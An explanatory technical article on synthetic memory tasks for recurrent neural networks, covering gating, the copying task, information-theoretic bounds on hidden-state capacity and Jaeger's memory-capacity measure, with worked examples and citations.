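# Synthetic memory tasks for recurrent networks: delayed reconstruction and bracket counting

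## Recurrent networks and the two places where they store information

A recurrent network is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a text or the samples of a sound recording, one element at a time. It carries a fixed-length vector of numbers from each step to the next. It cannot look back at earlier elements, so the vector has to contain whatever the network needs from them. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have studied what such a vector can hold with artificial tasks, where they know exactly what the network must retain and for how long. Two kinds are common. In delayed reconstruction, the network has to reproduce an earlier input after a delay. In bracket counting, it receives opening and closing brackets of several types, mixed with irrelevant symbols, and has to report how many brackets of each type are still open.

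The simplest recurrent network, the vanilla RNN, computes at step t

hₜ = s(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b).

Here xₜ is the current input and hₜ is the hidden state, the vector that passes from step to step. Each component of hₜ is a unit. The matrices W and U and the vector b contain the parameters, which the network learns during training and which stay fixed while it reads a sequence. The function s acts on each unit separately. Common choices are tanh, which squashes any number to between −1 and 1, and ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A readout then maps the hidden state to an answer. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) writes it as yₜ = σ(W_y hₜ), a linear map followed by a squashing function σ; many studies use only the linear map.

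Language models use recurrent layers again in 2026, mostly alongside attention. An attention layer keeps a separate record of every earlier token (a word or piece of a word). Later steps can look tokens up directly, but the layer's memory grows with the text. A recurrent layer's memory, called its state, stays the same size. Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, lists recurrent layers in 32 of 138 model descriptions, and all but one of the 32 also have attention. Three in four layers are recurrent in the model described in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026). Models combine the two kinds of layer because recurrent networks struggle with copying and recall, which *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes to their bounded state.

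### Gates

A vanilla RNN recomputes every unit at every step. To hold one number for 100 steps, it has to reproduce that number 100 times through W and s, and small errors can build up. Gated networks can keep a value more directly by using gates. A gate is a multiplier between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step from the current input and the previous state, using parameters specific to that gate.

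The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, keeps a second vector, the cell cₜ. In its now usual form the update is

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · nₜ,  hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ),

where the dots multiply component by component and nₜ is the new content that the network proposes to write. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old cell survives, the input gate iₜ how much new content enters, and the output gate oₜ how much of the cell shows in hₜ. An LSTM therefore carries two vectors from step to step, and an account of what it stores has to include both.

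The GRU (gated recurrent unit), from 2014, has no separate cell. Its update is

hₜ = zₜ · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) · nₜ,

a weighted average of old state and new content. A further gate, inside the computation of nₜ, controls how much of the old state goes into the proposal. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, point to the main difference: the LSTM sets its forget and input gates independently, while in the GRU one gate fixes both amounts, so that keeping more of the old means writing less of the new.

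Suppose the proposed content is close to 1 at every step. The cell of an LSTM with both gates fully open then goes roughly 1, 2, 3 and so on. A GRU that starts at 0 with zₜ = 0.9 goes roughly 0.1, 0.19, 0.271, and never gets past 1. Both can hold a value unchanged, the LSTM with fₜ = 1 and iₜ = 0 and the GRU with zₜ = 1, but only the LSTM can keep adding equal amounts to a single component without limit. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, use this bound to separate the two networks by computational power.

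Gates also make training easier. Backpropagation, the standard training method, calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the network's error by tracing the effect back through every step in between. In a vanilla RNN, each step multiplies the traced effect by another factor. If the factor is 0.9, the effect shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original strength over 100 steps and barely influences training. Along an LSTM cell, the factor is roughly the forget gate's value, and at 0.99 about 37% of the effect remains after 100 steps. Factors above 1 make the effect explode instead, though Chung and colleagues describe this as rarer.

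### Parameters and hidden state

A trained recurrent network stores information in its parameters and in its hidden state. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat these as two separate capacities, one for the task and one for the inputs. The parameters store what is true of every sequence, such as which closing bracket matches which opening one or at which step the answer is due, and the hidden state stores what is particular to the current sequence. If the same network reads two sequences that end in the same symbol and gives different answers, the difference must come from the hidden state, because the parameters were identical both times.

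The two stores also grow at different rates. Doubling the units doubles the size of the state but can nearly quadruple the parameters. A vanilla RNN with n units and m input components has n² + nm + n parameters, not counting the readout. A GRU has about three times as many and an LSTM about four times, because each gate has its own weights. Matching different architectures on one store therefore leaves them unequal on the other. Chung and colleagues gave each network about 20,000 parameters, which meant 36 units for the LSTM, 46 for the GRU and 100 for the vanilla RNN.

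In the speech experiment by Chung and colleagues, the vanilla RNN had 400 units and the LSTM had 195, at about 169,000 parameters each. The vanilla RNN therefore had the larger state, even counting the LSTM's cell. Yet on one of the two raw audio datasets its test loss was 6.44, against 2.70 for the LSTM and 3.59 for the GRU (lower is better). A shortage of units is very unlikely to explain this result. The three networks performed similarly on the music data, and Chung and colleagues drew no conclusion about which gated network is better.

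It can also be hard to tell how much information each store holds. Suppose an experimenter trains a network to repeat long sequences, but draws them all from a fixed list of 1,000. The state then has to hold only about ten bits, enough to identify the sequence, and the parameters can supply the rest. The network would seem to remember far more of its input than its state holds. To measure the state, a task has to use inputs that the parameters could not have stored.

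### The parts of a probe task

A probe task is an artificial task whose score serves as evidence about what a network stores or computes. In a small invented example, the network sees one of four letters, A to D, followed by 20 irrelevant symbols, and must then name the letter.

A random generator draws a new letter and new irrelevant symbols for every sequence. All four letters are equally likely, so nothing stored in the parameters can help the network guess the next one. The network receives the letters in one-hot coding, which gives each symbol its own input component and sets that component to 1 and all others to 0. If B is the second of 24 possible symbols, its code is a 1 in second place and 23 zeros. Numbering the symbols from 1 to 24 would be more compact, but it would place B between A and C, an order that has no meaning here.

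The 20 irrelevant symbols are distractors. The network must keep the letter while they arrive, and any of them might overwrite it. Some tasks instead use a plain delay with a constant or empty input, which is easier because no new information arrives that might displace the letter. The target is the answer the experimenter wants. Here it is the letter, and it is required only at the last step.

Training tries to minimize the loss, which for a choice among symbols is normally cross-entropy. The readout produces one number per letter, a function called softmax turns the four numbers into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct letter's probability, averaged over sequences. With base-2 logarithms, a network that has retained nothing can do no better than give each letter a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 2 bits. A probability of 0.9 on the correct letter gives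 a loss of 0.15 bits, while 0.01 gives 6.6 bits, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

When the target is a real number, the usual loss is squared error, the average of (answer − target)². A network with no information about the target does best by always answering with the target's mean, which gives an error equal to the target's variance. If the error is a quarter of the variance, the readout has recovered the other 75%.

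The experimenter reports the score on new sequences. It may be the loss itself, the share of variance recovered or the percentage of correct answers, called accuracy. Accuracy is easier to interpret than cross-entropy, but backpropagation cannot use it because it jumps when an answer switches between right and wrong and otherwise does not respond to small changes in the parameters.

### Why bits need a precision

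It would be natural to ask next how many bits a hidden state of a given size can hold. For exact real numbers the question has no finite answer. Let a single unit receive a random bit xₜ at each step and update by

hₜ = (hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)/2,

which is the recurrent update with both weights at one half and no squashing. Starting from 0, the inputs 1, 1, 0 take it to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375. In binary, 0.375 is 0.011: the three inputs, newest first. Every further step shifts the digits one place to the right and puts the new bit in front. After a million steps the one number contains a million bits, and exact arithmetic could get them all back.

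This soon fails on real hardware. If each of d units can take 2ᵇ values, the state can take 2ᵇᵈ values and holds at most bd bits, so 100 units at 32 bits hold at most 3,200 bits. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the unit above starts to lose its oldest inputs after about two dozen steps. Weiss and colleagues make the same point about a well-known construction that stores a stack of binary digits in one number g. Pushing a 0 replaces g with g/4 + 1/4, which divides its distance from 1/3 by four. After roughly 15 pushes, the change is too small for a 32-bit number to represent.

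Noise also limits how much information can be read from a unit, even when the numbers are exact. If Gaussian noise of variance σ² is added to a unit whose own values have variance at most P, one reading of that unit gives at most ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits, by Shannon's formula. When P is a thousand times σ², the limit is about five bits.

Results about what recurrent networks can compute depend on the same condition. Proofs that they can simulate any computer program assume unlimited precision. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that with finite precision, GRUs and one-layer ReLU networks are exactly as powerful as finite automata, machines with a fixed list of possible states. But Weiss and colleagues hold that a finite-precision ReLU network can count without bound, which no finite automaton can do. The two papers probably disagree because they use "finite precision" in different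 senses. A fixed number of bits cannot store a count that grows without limit.

### Present, extractable, learnable

A score on a probe task is evidence about whether the state contains the information, whether a given readout can extract it, and whether training finds weights that store and extract it. Some of these can be true while others are false.

With exact arithmetic, the unit that stores bits as binary digits retains every past input. A readout that repeatedly doubles the number and removes the whole part can extract all of them. A linear readout, which can only scale the number and add a constant, recovers 75% of the variance of the newest bit, 19% of the one before and under 5% of the one before that. So the claim that the state retains the input is incomplete unless the readout is specified. There is still a good argument for keeping the readout linear. If a state held only the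 raw brackets, a large enough network on top could do the counting itself, and the experimenter would wrongly credit the recurrent part with the count.

Training may never find the weights that solve a task, even when such weights exist. Weiss and colleagues think backpropagation is unlikely to find carefully engineered constructions, such as the one that stores a stack in a single number.

A high score on a well-designed task establishes all three claims, because the answer could only have come through the state. In the letter task, if the loss is 0.5 bits when blind guessing gives 2 bits, the state carries at least 1.5 bits about the letter. A low score establishes much less, because even with a loss of 2 bits, the state may still contain the whole letter in a form that this readout cannot use.

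In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ran a text through two current language models that combine attention with recurrence, discarded either the attention records or the recurrent state, and then asked about the text. With only the recurrent state left, the models never retrieved the value stored under a given key in a small dictionary, but they still mostly obeyed an instruction to answer in a particular language. The same division of labour appeared when the researchers combined intact attention records from one text with an intact recurrent state from another, which avoids any damage that discarding half of a model's memory might cause. They limit their claim to what the state drives in the model's output. They did not train separate readouts to test whether the state also contains the dictionary entries.

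Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, show that training affects how well a model uses its recurrent state. They blocked attention in a similar model, Qwen3.5-4B, so that only the recurrent state connected a question to the text it was about. With attention blocked, the model answered 5.1% of questions correctly before ordinary fine-tuning and 5.0% after it, while its accuracy without the block rose from 30.2% to 34.6%. When they added a training term that forced information through the recurrent state, performance through that state alone improved substantially, and accuracy without the block was 3.9 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The architecture and state size were unchanged, so ordinary fine-tuning was responsible for at least part of the earlier failure.

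## Reconstructing one input after a fixed delay

The simplest way to measure what a hidden state can hold is to give a network one random vector and have it output the same vector some steps later. Collins and colleagues used vectors of 64 numbers, each drawn independently and uniformly between −√3 and √3, which gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Because the numbers are independent, the network cannot use some of them to predict the others. It had to output all 64 after 12 steps, and the loss was the squared error.

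The experiment covered six architectures: the vanilla RNN, a ReLU version whose recurrent matrix is initialized to the identity, the GRU, the LSTM and two gated networks the researchers designed. They tested single layers and stacks, in which each layer's hidden state is the input to the layer above, and used layer sizes above and below 64 units. An automatic tuner searched for good training settings, usually over hundreds or thousands of complete training runs per network.

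Networks with at least 64 units per layer reproduced the vector almost perfectly. Smaller networks all left an error, and its size depended only on the number of units per layer, regardless of architecture or depth. Collins and colleagues summarize this as storing about one real number per hidden unit.

### Where the curve comes from

Suppose the readout is linear, as it usually is, and takes its input from a layer of n units. The answer is then a fixed vector plus n other fixed vectors, each multiplied by the value of one unit, so it can vary in at most n directions of the 64-dimensional space. In the 64 − n directions at right angles to these, the answer is the same whatever the input was. But the input varies in those directions too, with variance 1 in each, so a constant answer leaves an error of at least 1 in each. The total error is therefore at least 64 − n, and the average error per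 number is at least

1 − n/64.

A linear code reaches this minimum. A network with 48 units can keep the first 48 numbers and output 0 for the other 16, giving an error of 16/64 = 0.25. With 32 units the error is 0.5, and with 63 it is about 0.016. Keeping the input's components along any other 48 perpendicular directions would give the same error, since the input varies by the same amount in every direction.

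The minimum holds however the network computes its units. An LSTM with 48 units carries 96 numbers from step to step if we count its cell, but hₜ has only 48 components, so its error cannot fall below 0.25 either. No architecture with a linear readout could therefore have had an error below the curve. The experiment shows that careful tuning brought all of them down to it. This is weak evidence that their recurrent parts can hold equal amounts of information, because a linear readout would not have revealed any extra capacity.

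For stacked networks, "per unit" means per unit in one layer, because eight layers of 64 units contain 512 units but still return 64 numbers.

With 64 units, weights that solve the task are easy to write down. One solution sets U, W and the readout to the identity matrix, sets b and the initial state to zero, and leaves out the squashing function for now. The first step then stores the input vector, so h₁ = x. If all later inputs are zero, each later step copies the state, so hₜ = hₜ₋₁. The same weights work for any delay, not just 12 steps.

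Activation functions complicate this only slightly. With tanh, the network can shrink the vector to 1% of its size at the input and multiply it by 100 at the output. The stored values then stay below 0.018 in magnitude, where tanh changes a number by at most about 0.01% per step, or roughly 0.1% over the whole delay. ReLU would set negative numbers to zero, but Collins and colleagues let their networks learn the starting state. If every unit starts at 2, none goes below zero, and the readout can subtract the 2.

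This solution assumes that the vector appears only at the first step. Collins and colleagues do not say so in their definition of the task, but they describe the test as measuring the ability "to store a single input vector", which suggests one presentation. In a separate experiment on how much the parameters can store, they let the tuner choose between showing the input once and showing it at every step, but they list no such choice here. If the vector were still present at step 12, the network could pass it straight to the readout and would need no memory. The curve cannot distinguish the two cases, because the readout would impose the same minimum in both.

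### From real numbers to bits

"One real number per unit" is a count of dimensions and doesn't specify how precise each number is. A unit counts as one dimension whether it returns its number to two decimal places or seven.

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, gives the smallest number of bits with which any code can store a random quantity at a given average squared error D. For a number drawn uniformly with variance 1, this minimum is at least ½ log₂(0.70/D) bits. Simple rounding comes close to this bound. It divides the range into k equal intervals, stores which interval the number falls in, and answers with that interval's midpoint. The average squared error D is 1/k², and rounding uses log₂ k bits, which equals ½ log₂(1/D).

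At an error of 0.25, rounding needs only two intervals, so it stores the sign of each number and reconstructs it as plus or minus 0.87. This takes one bit per number, or 64 bits for the vector. The theoretical minimum is about 48 bits, so a network that reaches this error must carry at least that much information about the input in its state. The linear code with the same error keeps 48 numbers, which take up 1,536 bits at 32 bits each.

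| Average error per number | Units needed by a linear code | Bits needed by rounding, whole vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 48 | 64 |
| 0.0625 | 60 | 128 |
| 0.01 | 64 | 213 |
| 0.0001 | 64 | 425 |

With a nonlinear code, three units could in principle match the score of 48 units, because the 64 signs fit into three 32-bit numbers. Decoding them would require a nonlinear readout, since three units with a linear readout cannot score below 61/64, or about 0.95.

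Packed codes are also sensitive to small disturbances. Suppose a unit stores 0.37 and 0.82 together as 0.3782. A disturbance of 0.005 turns this into 0.3832, which changes the first number only from 0.37 to 0.38 but the second from 0.82 to 0.32. In a linear code, the error in each decoded number is proportional to the disturbance, which is one reason to expect training to produce a linear code instead.

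### What one vector leaves untested

The task has no added noise, so a network can solve it even if the vector fades almost to zero. If the state halves at every step, it shrinks by a factor of 2,048 after 11 steps, and a readout that multiplies by 2,048 restores it. This network gets the same score as one that copies the vector at full size. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the final state would distinguish them. The faded vector, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, would be too small to recover accurately, while the full-size copy would gain a mean squared error of only 0.0001.

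The task also has only one delay, and the network has nothing else to store. Collins and colleagues call it a simpler measure than earlier ones, in which a new input arrives at every step. One earlier measure, total memory capacity, adds up how much a readout can recover at each delay. They also argue that input memory is not a practical bottleneck, but that claim needs evidence from other tasks.

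Having to store several inputs at once can change which networks do well. In *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs*, Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026) studied networks that receive a new input at every step and must always output the one from p steps earlier, so they have to hold every input that arrived in between. They prove that when each input is a single number, a linear recurrent network with L layers of n units can delay the inputs by at most L(n − 1) steps.

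Depth therefore helps here, although it made no difference with a single vector. The first layer can store the most recent inputs and pass the oldest of them to the second layer, and so on up the stack. A single vector that appears once must enter the first layer all at one step, so there is nothing to divide among the layers.

For the same delay, a deep network can need fewer parameters than a shallow one, though more units. To delay a number by 24 steps, a one-layer network needs 25 units and, by the formula of Lizaire and colleagues, 675 parameters. A network with four layers of seven units does the same with 28 units and 378 parameters. Lizaire and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with five-dimensional inputs and a delay of eight steps. Shallow networks had lower error when the number of units was equal, and deep networks did when the number of parameters was equal.

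Other tasks keep the real numbers but ask for a whole sequence. In one from *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026), the model receives 100 vectors of ten numbers each and must then reproduce them in order, again under squared error. The total is 1,000 numbers instead of 64, but the readout produces only ten at a time, and between outputs the recurrent part can decode what it has stored. The minimum derived above therefore no longer ties the score to the number of units.

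### The copying task

Most work on delayed recall uses symbols instead of real numbers. The copying task goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 LSTM paper. In the current standard version, the network reads a sequence of T + 20 steps, made up of ten symbols drawn at random from an alphabet of eight, then T − 1 blanks, a marker, and ten more blanks. It must output blanks until the marker has passed, then the ten symbols in their original order. There are 8¹⁰ equally likely strings, so a network that can copy any of them must store 10 × log₂ 8 = 30 bits across the delay.

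The score is usually the cross-entropy averaged over all T + 20 steps. A network without memory can still learn when to output blanks, and can then give each of the eight symbols a probability of 1/8. With natural logarithms, its loss is

10 ln 8 / (T + 20).

This baseline loss is 0.095 at T = 200 and 0.020 at T = 1,000. It looks small because the correct output at most steps is a blank, which adds almost no loss, so a low loss is meaningful only when compared with this baseline.

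The results in *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) are easy to misread. At T = 200, an LSTM with 168,000 parameters reached a loss of 0.07 and an accuracy of 97%, and a network of 2,300 parameters built around a quantum circuit did equally well. But 210 of the 220 correct answers are blanks. If accuracy counts every step, as the loss does, the memoryless guesser already gets 96%, and 97% means about three or four of the ten symbols were correct. The loss is consistent with this. Summed over the sequence, it is about 5.4 lower than the guesser's, or roughly 8 bits, so the networks demonstrably kept about 8 of the 30 bits. A smaller LSTM, with a loss of 0.25, did worse than the guesser. Only scoRNN, a network designed for such tasks, came close to a perfect score.

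### A solution built from rotations

*Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks* (Henaff, Szlam and LeCun, 2016) gives explicit weights that solve the task. The identity matrix is enough for a single vector but fails here. If the network only adds a vector to its state for each symbol it reads, the strings AB and BA produce the same state, because the sum records which symbols appeared but not their order.

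Their solution uses rotation to mark the order. The main part of the state has 2d units in d pairs, and each pair works like the hand of a clock. At every step, the matrix W turns each hand by its own fixed angle. Each angle is a random whole multiple of 1/(T + S) of a full turn, where S is the number of symbols to remember, so all hands are back where they started after T + S steps.

Each symbol has a random vector of length 1, which the network adds to the state when it reads that symbol. The answer for a symbol is due exactly T + S steps later, when its vector has returned to its original position. The vectors of the other symbols, which entered earlier or later, are still rotated away from their original positions and look like random noise. The readout takes the dot product of the state with each of the eight symbol vectors and picks the symbol with the highest result. The correct symbol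 scores 1, plus noise with a variance of about (S − 1)/d. The next symbol's vector returns to its original position one step later.

One more unit controls when the network outputs blanks. It is negative until the marker arrives and positive afterwards, and while it is negative, the readout gives the blank the highest score.

For ten symbols and d = 128, the noise has a variance of about 0.07 and a typical size of 0.27, compared with a signal of 1. At this d, the network uses 257 units to hold 30 bits. The required d grows in proportion to the length of the string and only weakly with the size of the alphabet. It hardly depends on the delay, because rotation does not shrink the vectors.

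A random orthogonal matrix, which leaves all lengths unchanged, is already close to such a set of clocks, so training only has to adjust the angles. This explains a result from Henaff and colleagues, who trained networks of 80 units with no squashing function between steps. Networks that started from a random orthogonal matrix solved the task almost immediately, while those that started from the identity never did. An LSTM eventually beat the guesser, but only after long training.

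They then moved the marker to a random position. The clocks return only after a fixed number of steps, so this solution no longer works, and none of the linear networks beat guessing even at T = 100. The LSTM solved this version, but slowly. The amount to remember was the same in both versions, so the orthogonal network's quick success had depended on a fixed delay.

A larger state doesn't guarantee success either. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) reports copying experiments with ten data symbols in which a standard recurrent network and an orthogonal one both failed, even though the number of units grew in proportion to the sequence length. Henaff and colleagues, by contrast, report quick success. Their networks had no squashing function between steps, which may partly explain the difference.

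### Adding symbols until networks fail

With ten symbols, the main difficulty is the length of the delay. Ziv (2019) also increased the amount to remember in *Depth Enables Long-Term Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Ziv trained orthogonal networks of one, two and three layers, with about 8,000 to 66,000 parameters, and counted a network as successful if it reproduced every symbol with more than 99% accuracy. One experiment increased the delay up to 1,500 steps. Another increased the length of the string from 30 to 200 symbols and recorded the most bits each network could copy.

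At every size, three layers did better than two, and two did better than one. Among the smallest networks, shallow ones failed at any delay above zero, whereas deeper ones succeeded. However, the comparison held the number of parameters fixed, which can give deeper networks more units. By the parameter formula of Lizaire and colleagues, 65,536 parameters allow about 255 units in one layer but a total of 342 across three. The count would differ somewhat for Ziv's orthogonal matrices, but some of the advantage of depth may come from a larger total state.

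### How much a finite state can copy

A short counting argument sets a limit that no architecture or training method can get around. Suppose the state has B bits, so that it can take at most 2ᴮ different values. Once the network has read the string and the marker, everything it outputs depends on the state alone. Two strings that lead to the same state get the same output, which can be correct for at most one of them. The network can therefore copy at most 2ᴮ strings. If there are Dᴸ equally likely strings of length L over an alphabet of D symbols, the share it copies without error is at most

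2ᴮ / Dᴸ.

Copying all of them requires B to be at least L log₂ D. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this for every model with a fixed-size state, regardless of how many parameters it has or how much computation it does per step. The bound also holds if the model receives the correct previous symbol before each answer (teacher forcing), because for a given starting state there is still only one string on which all its predictions are right.

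The limit reduces whole-string accuracy much more than per-symbol accuracy. In the standard task, a network with a 15-bit state can copy at most one string in 32,768. But it can store five of the ten symbols exactly and guess the others, which gets more than half of the symbols right on average. Whole-string accuracy can therefore be close to zero while the state still holds much of the input.

The theorem of Jelassi and colleagues rules out copying only for strings with more bits than the state. A network with a large enough state can copy strings of any fixed length. For example, a network with ten slots can copy every string of ten symbols by writing each symbol into the next free slot and later reading the slots in order. Jelassi and colleagues themselves point out that 1,000 32-bit numbers have room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Later work sometimes states the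 result too strongly. *The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026) cites Jelassi and colleagues and describes the copy task as "provably impossible to solve via models of finite memory", a class in which it includes all recurrent networks.

### How close trained networks come

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers (which are built from attention layers), Mamba (a recurrent model designed for language) and LSTMs to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. The LSTM, with about 40 million parameters, learned to copy shorter strings but not strings of 300 letters. A random string of 300 letters contains about 1,410 bits, which fit into 45 numbers of 32 bits. An LSTM of that size has far more than 45 units, so the counting limit cannot explain its failure.

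A test on longer strings supports the same conclusion. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, all the models copied such strings perfectly, but the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer. Mamba's state was large enough to hold 60 letters, since it could learn to copy 300 when trained on strings of that length. The procedure it had learned evidently did not work beyond the lengths it was trained on.

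The training method also affects performance. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) compares backpropagation with a method that uses a transformer as a teacher. The teacher learns to compress everything read so far into a small state, and the recurrent network then learns to get from each state to the next. On a version of the task in which the network returns the string in reverse order, this method beat backpropagation at every string length and state size tested. Both methods trained the same recurrent architecture, so backpropagation had left some of the state's capacity unused.

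In a smaller experiment in the same work, the state had only two numbers. The teacher's states formed a tree, with a separate place for every possible string. A nonlinear code of this kind could store more than one number per unit. However, the transformer learned it with access to the whole string, rather than a recurrent network learning it by backpropagation.

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements. Linear attention is a recurrent layer whose state is a matrix rather than a vector. At each step, the layer adds to its state the outer product of two vectors computed from the current token. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to copy random tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096, which is 12 bits per token. They froze the state during the answer and used teacher forcing.

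The trained layers correctly copied about one token for every 30 numbers in the state. Six variants of the layer, with different rules for erasing old content, came within about 6% of each other at equal state size. At this ratio, a state of 1,024 numbers holds about 34 tokens. The counting limit for 1,024 numbers of 32 bits is about 2,730 tokens, some 80 times as many. The trained layers stored about 0.4 bits per number.

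The ratio changed little at a much larger scale. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave single layers 4,096 random tokens to copy, from a vocabulary of 32,000. Their capacity estimate for a layer of that size implies a state of about 130,000 numbers. Plain linear attention got 3,743 tokens right, or about 0.4 bits per number. A variant called DeltaNet, which corrects what it has stored under a similar key before writing, got 3,701. The variants differed more at this scale, though. Kimi Delta Attention, which has a separate forget gate for each channel of its state, got only 1,988 with the same state size. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that many of its gates had not learned to stay close to 1, so the layer kept erasing what it had stored.

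They also tested complete language models of about 340 million parameters on ordinary text. Here teacher forcing helps even a model that remembers nothing, because the previous words make the next one easier to guess. With a passage of 4,096 tokens, a DeltaNet model correctly predicted about half of the tokens in the copy, and it did almost as well when it had never seen the original. After fine-tuning on copying, the same model reached 99.8%. Fine-tuning did not enlarge its state, so the earlier score had measured what ordinary language training teaches a model to keep. However, fine-tuning also reduced next-token accuracy on text without an earlier copy from 49.4% to 22.4%.

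## Reconstructing every past input from the current state

Around 2002, Herbert Jaeger introduced a harder test than storing one vector with no new input. The network receives a new random number at every step. One readout has to return the number from one step ago, another the number from two steps ago, and so on, all from the same current state. Jaeger devised the test for echo state networks, whose internal weights are random and fixed, so only the readouts need training. Each readout is a linear regression on the state, and adding one for a longer delay doesn't change the others.

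Jaeger's *A Tutorial on Training Recurrent Neural Networks* gives an example of a 20-unit network with inputs drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, which have a variance of about 0.083. On new data, the mean squared error was 0.0000047 at a delay of 4 steps, 0.0007 at 8, 0.04 at 16 and 0.12 at 20. The readouts recovered nearly all of the variance at 4 steps, 99% at 8 and about half at 16. At 20 steps the readout did worse than always answering zero, which can happen only on data it was not fitted to.

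To compare networks, let the inputs xₜ be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The capacity at delay k is the share of variance that the best linear readout recovers:

m(k) = 1 − (mean squared error in reconstructing xₜ₋ₖ).

The value of m(k) is 1 for perfect recall and 0 if the readout can do no better than a constant. Total memory capacity is the sum of m(k) over all delays. Jaeger starts the sum at k = 1, while *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks* (White, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2004) starts at k = 0 and so includes the current input. The two totals differ by at most 1. The calculations below start at k = 0.

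### Why the total cannot exceed the number of units

Jaeger proved that a network of N units has a total memory capacity of at most N. The proof is short if we treat random quantities as vectors. We subtract the mean from each quantity, then define its squared length as its variance and the inner product of two quantities as their covariance. The past inputs then all have length 1, and they are at right angles to one another because they are independent.

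The values of the N units are vectors too. A linear readout can only produce combinations of them, and these combinations form a space of some dimension d, which is at most N. The best estimate of xₜ₋ₖ is its perpendicular projection onto this space. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the projection is 1 minus the squared error, which is m(k). If e₁, …, e_d are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the space, then

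m(k) = ⟨e₁, xₜ₋ₖ⟩² + … + ⟨e_d, xₜ₋ₖ⟩².

The first term, summed over all delays, is at most 1, because the numbers ⟨e₁, xₜ₋ₖ⟩ are the components of the unit vector e₁ along perpendicular directions, and their squares sum to at most its squared length. The same bound holds for each of the d terms, so the total is at most d, which is at most N.

The same argument gives the minimum error of 64 − n in the single-vector task.

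The proof also applies to nonlinear networks, but they usually fall short of N. Their units may contain products such as xₜ₋₁xₜ₋₂, which take up part of the length of the vectors e but have no covariance with any single input. A linear network can also fall short if its units duplicate one another. Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020), in *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks*, prove that without noise the total for a linear network is exactly the number of linearly independent vectors among v, Wv, W²v and so on, where v holds the input weights. If 100 separate units all decay at the same rate, all these vectors are multiples of v and the total is 1. If the 100 rates all differ and every unit receives the input, the total is 100 in exact arithmetic.

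The bound assumes independent inputs. If every input repeated the first one, a single unit could return the entire history, and the sum would grow without limit even though there was only one number to store. Gonon and colleagues derive bounds for dependent inputs that account for their correlations.

It also depends on the linear readout. In the talk *Fisher information, compressed sensing, and the origins of sequence memory*, Surya Ganguli considers inputs that are mostly zero. A nonlinear procedure can reconstruct such inputs by looking for the history with the smallest total magnitude that would have produced the current state. If a fraction f of the inputs is nonzero, this can recover inputs from on the order of N/(f log(1/f)) steps back, which is more than N when f is small.

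### The same total, spread differently

In a delay line, each unit passes its value to the next one at every step. The first unit holds the current input, the second holds the previous one, and the last unit drops its value when the next arrives. With N units, m(k) is 1 for the last N inputs and 0 for all earlier ones, so the values of m(k) sum to N.

At the other extreme is a single unit that decays by a factor a between 0 and 1:

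hₜ = a hₜ₋₁ + xₜ = xₜ + a xₜ₋₁ + a² xₜ₋₂ + …

Its variance is 1 + a² + a⁴ + … = 1/(1 − a²), and its covariance with xₜ₋ₖ is aᵏ. The recoverable share is the squared covariance divided by the variance:

m(k) = (1 − a²) a²ᵏ.

This sums to 1 over all delays for every a. With a = 0, the unit recovers the current input perfectly but no earlier inputs, while with a = 0.9 it partially recovers many inputs but none of them well.

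| Decay factor a | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 5 | Delay 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 15% | 6.6% | 0.3% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1 |

The unit described earlier that stores bits as binary digits is the case a = 0.5.

Larger networks can trade depth for accuracy in the same way. Suppose the last unit of a delay line feeds back into the first, forming a ring, and every link multiplies by r. An input then returns to the first unit after N steps, multiplied by rᴺ, and mixes with the new input. Each unit behaves like the decaying unit with a = rᴺ, and the ring recovers a share of 1 − r²ᴺ of each of the latest N inputs. Rodan and Tiňo show in *Minimum Complexity Echo State Network* that the total for linear rings can come arbitrarily close to N.

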